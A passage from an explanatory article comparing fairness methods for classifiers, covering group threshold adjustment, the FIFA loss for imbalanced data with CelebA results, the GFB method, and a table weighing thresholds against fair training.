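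The data split may explain part of fair training's accuracy advantage. On Adult, LinearPost used about 17,000 records to train its model and another 17,000 to calibrate the predictions and compute the adjustment, while fair training used all 34,000 to train its models. The difference was much smaller on ACSIncome, where LinearPost trained its model on 63% of the records and fair training used 70%.

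Very small tolerances sharply reduced LinearPost's accuracy. In a separate comparison, Xian and Zhao gave the model each person's actual group. This made the scores more accurate but widened the gaps before adjustment. In most cases, adjustment could then reach smaller gaps than with predicted groups. Withholding the group therefore makes threshold adjustment less effective, although it remained competitive in these tests.

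### Fair training for imbalanced data

Fair training can be adapted to small cells. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, changed the training loss so that a model has to be right by a wider margin for people in rare cells. A wider margin leaves more room for new people who differ a little from the training examples. During training, the method subtracts an amount from the model's score for the correct answer:

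Δ(y, a) = C / ñ(y)^(1/4) + δ(y, a).

Here ñ(y) is the number of examples with outcome y, adjusted downwards if the groups within that outcome are small. The developer tunes C and δ, setting δ to zero for the larger group. If one outcome's adjusted number is a sixteenth of the other's, its first term is twice as large. The final model doesn't need a person's group as an input.

Deng and colleagues combined this loss with the grid-search version of the reductions method. They trained a neural network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. Each gap below is the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps. Balanced error, the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, is calculated from their published combined score.

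| Tolerance | Training loss | Gap in training | Gap on new photos | Balanced error on new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Ordinary | 6.7 points | 20.3 points | 7.7% |
| 1 point | FIFA | 5.3 points | 2.8 points | 10.7% |
| 5 points | Ordinary | 9.5 points | 17.9 points | 8.2% |
| 5 points | FIFA | 2.6 points | 3.3 points | 9.4% |
| 10 points | Ordinary | 11.4 points | 26.2 points | 7.3% |
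| 10 points | FIFA | 3.1 points | 2.7 points | 10.4% |

With the ordinary loss, the gap roughly doubled or tripled on new photographs. FIFA kept it near 3 points, but its balanced error was 1 to 3 points higher. An earlier method that allows for rare outcomes but ignores groups already reduced the gap to between 3 and 6 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on treating the groups separately.

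The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because Deng and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the test data, and FIFA had more settings to tune. When they repeated the training 20 times with those settings, FIFA still had the smaller gaps. The benefit was less consistent for logistic regression, which is much less able to memorise training data. With a tolerance of 1 point, FIFA reduced the gap on new people from 6.7 points to 2.8 in the Adult data, but only from 4.43 to 4.35 in the Dutch census.

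Deng and colleagues did not compare FIFA with group thresholds, although thresholds set on held-back photographs would be an obvious alternative. The experiment shows that fair training can be made more reliable for imbalanced data, but not whether FIFA works better than adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary network.

### Training a model to be adjusted later

A developer can also train the model for later adjustment. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) do this in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, using a method called Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB). The method supports several fairness criteria, but they tested it only for demographic parity and left equalised odds and more than two groups to future work.

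When a developer loosens the tolerance, the thresholds move away from the position that closes the gap completely, and only people whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds get a different decision. If many of these people have scores close to the original thresholds, a small loosening recovers much of the lost accuracy. GFB therefore learns a transformation of the features that moves such people's scores towards the original thresholds, while a second term in the training loss keeps the predictions accurate. The developer can then choose any tolerance without retraining.

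Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB with FairBayes, which applies thresholds to an ordinary model, and with two fair-training methods, FairBiNN and EPO. In each run, they trained one GFB model and one FairBayes model and tried ten tolerances on each, while the fair-training methods needed a new model for every setting. The scores below measure how much of the plot of accuracy against fairness each method's results cover. Higher scores are better.

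| Data set | Thresholds, ordinary model | Thresholds, GFB model | FairBiNN | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| UTKFace (photos) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Adult (table) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| COMPAS (table) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

GFB scored higher than ordinary thresholds on all four data sets, but the size of the improvement is uncertain for the tabular data. On Adult, the difference was less than 0.02, and each method's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04 over five runs. On COMPAS, the standard deviation for ordinary thresholds was 0.08, larger than the difference. The improvement was clearest on CelebA, where the standard deviations were 0.03 or less.

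Fair training also scored highest on two of the four data sets, although FairBiNN did poorly at some other settings. On a second measure, which penalises such poor results, GFB was best on every data set. Sakata and Fukuchi's results are therefore consistent with the limits of the larger experiment. Scores from ordinary training may be good enough for thresholds on large tables, while a different kind of training has more scope to improve results on images.

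### The two approaches compared

The practical differences depend partly on the version of each method. In the table, fair training refers mainly to the reductions method.

| | Group thresholds | Fair training |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The model's scores are enough | The developer must control the training and have the training data |
| Group data at decision time | The standard method needs each person's group; LinearPost can use predicted probabilities | Not needed |
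| Labels per cell | About 250 positives per group for a 5-point margin on a TPR of 80%, from records the model has not seen | As many to check the gap, and often more to train a complex model whose gap stays small on new people |
| Computing cost | Usually seconds after scoring | Roughly 10 to 100 times ordinary training for reductions; much less for FairGBM |
| Randomisation | Usually necessary for exact equalised odds; a small tolerance may remove it | The main version picks a model at random for each decision; grid search does not |
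| Control of the gap | The developer can choose any tolerance and change it later, but small cells make the true gap uncertain | The developer sets the tolerance before training; the resulting gap can differ from it, and a new tolerance requires retraining |
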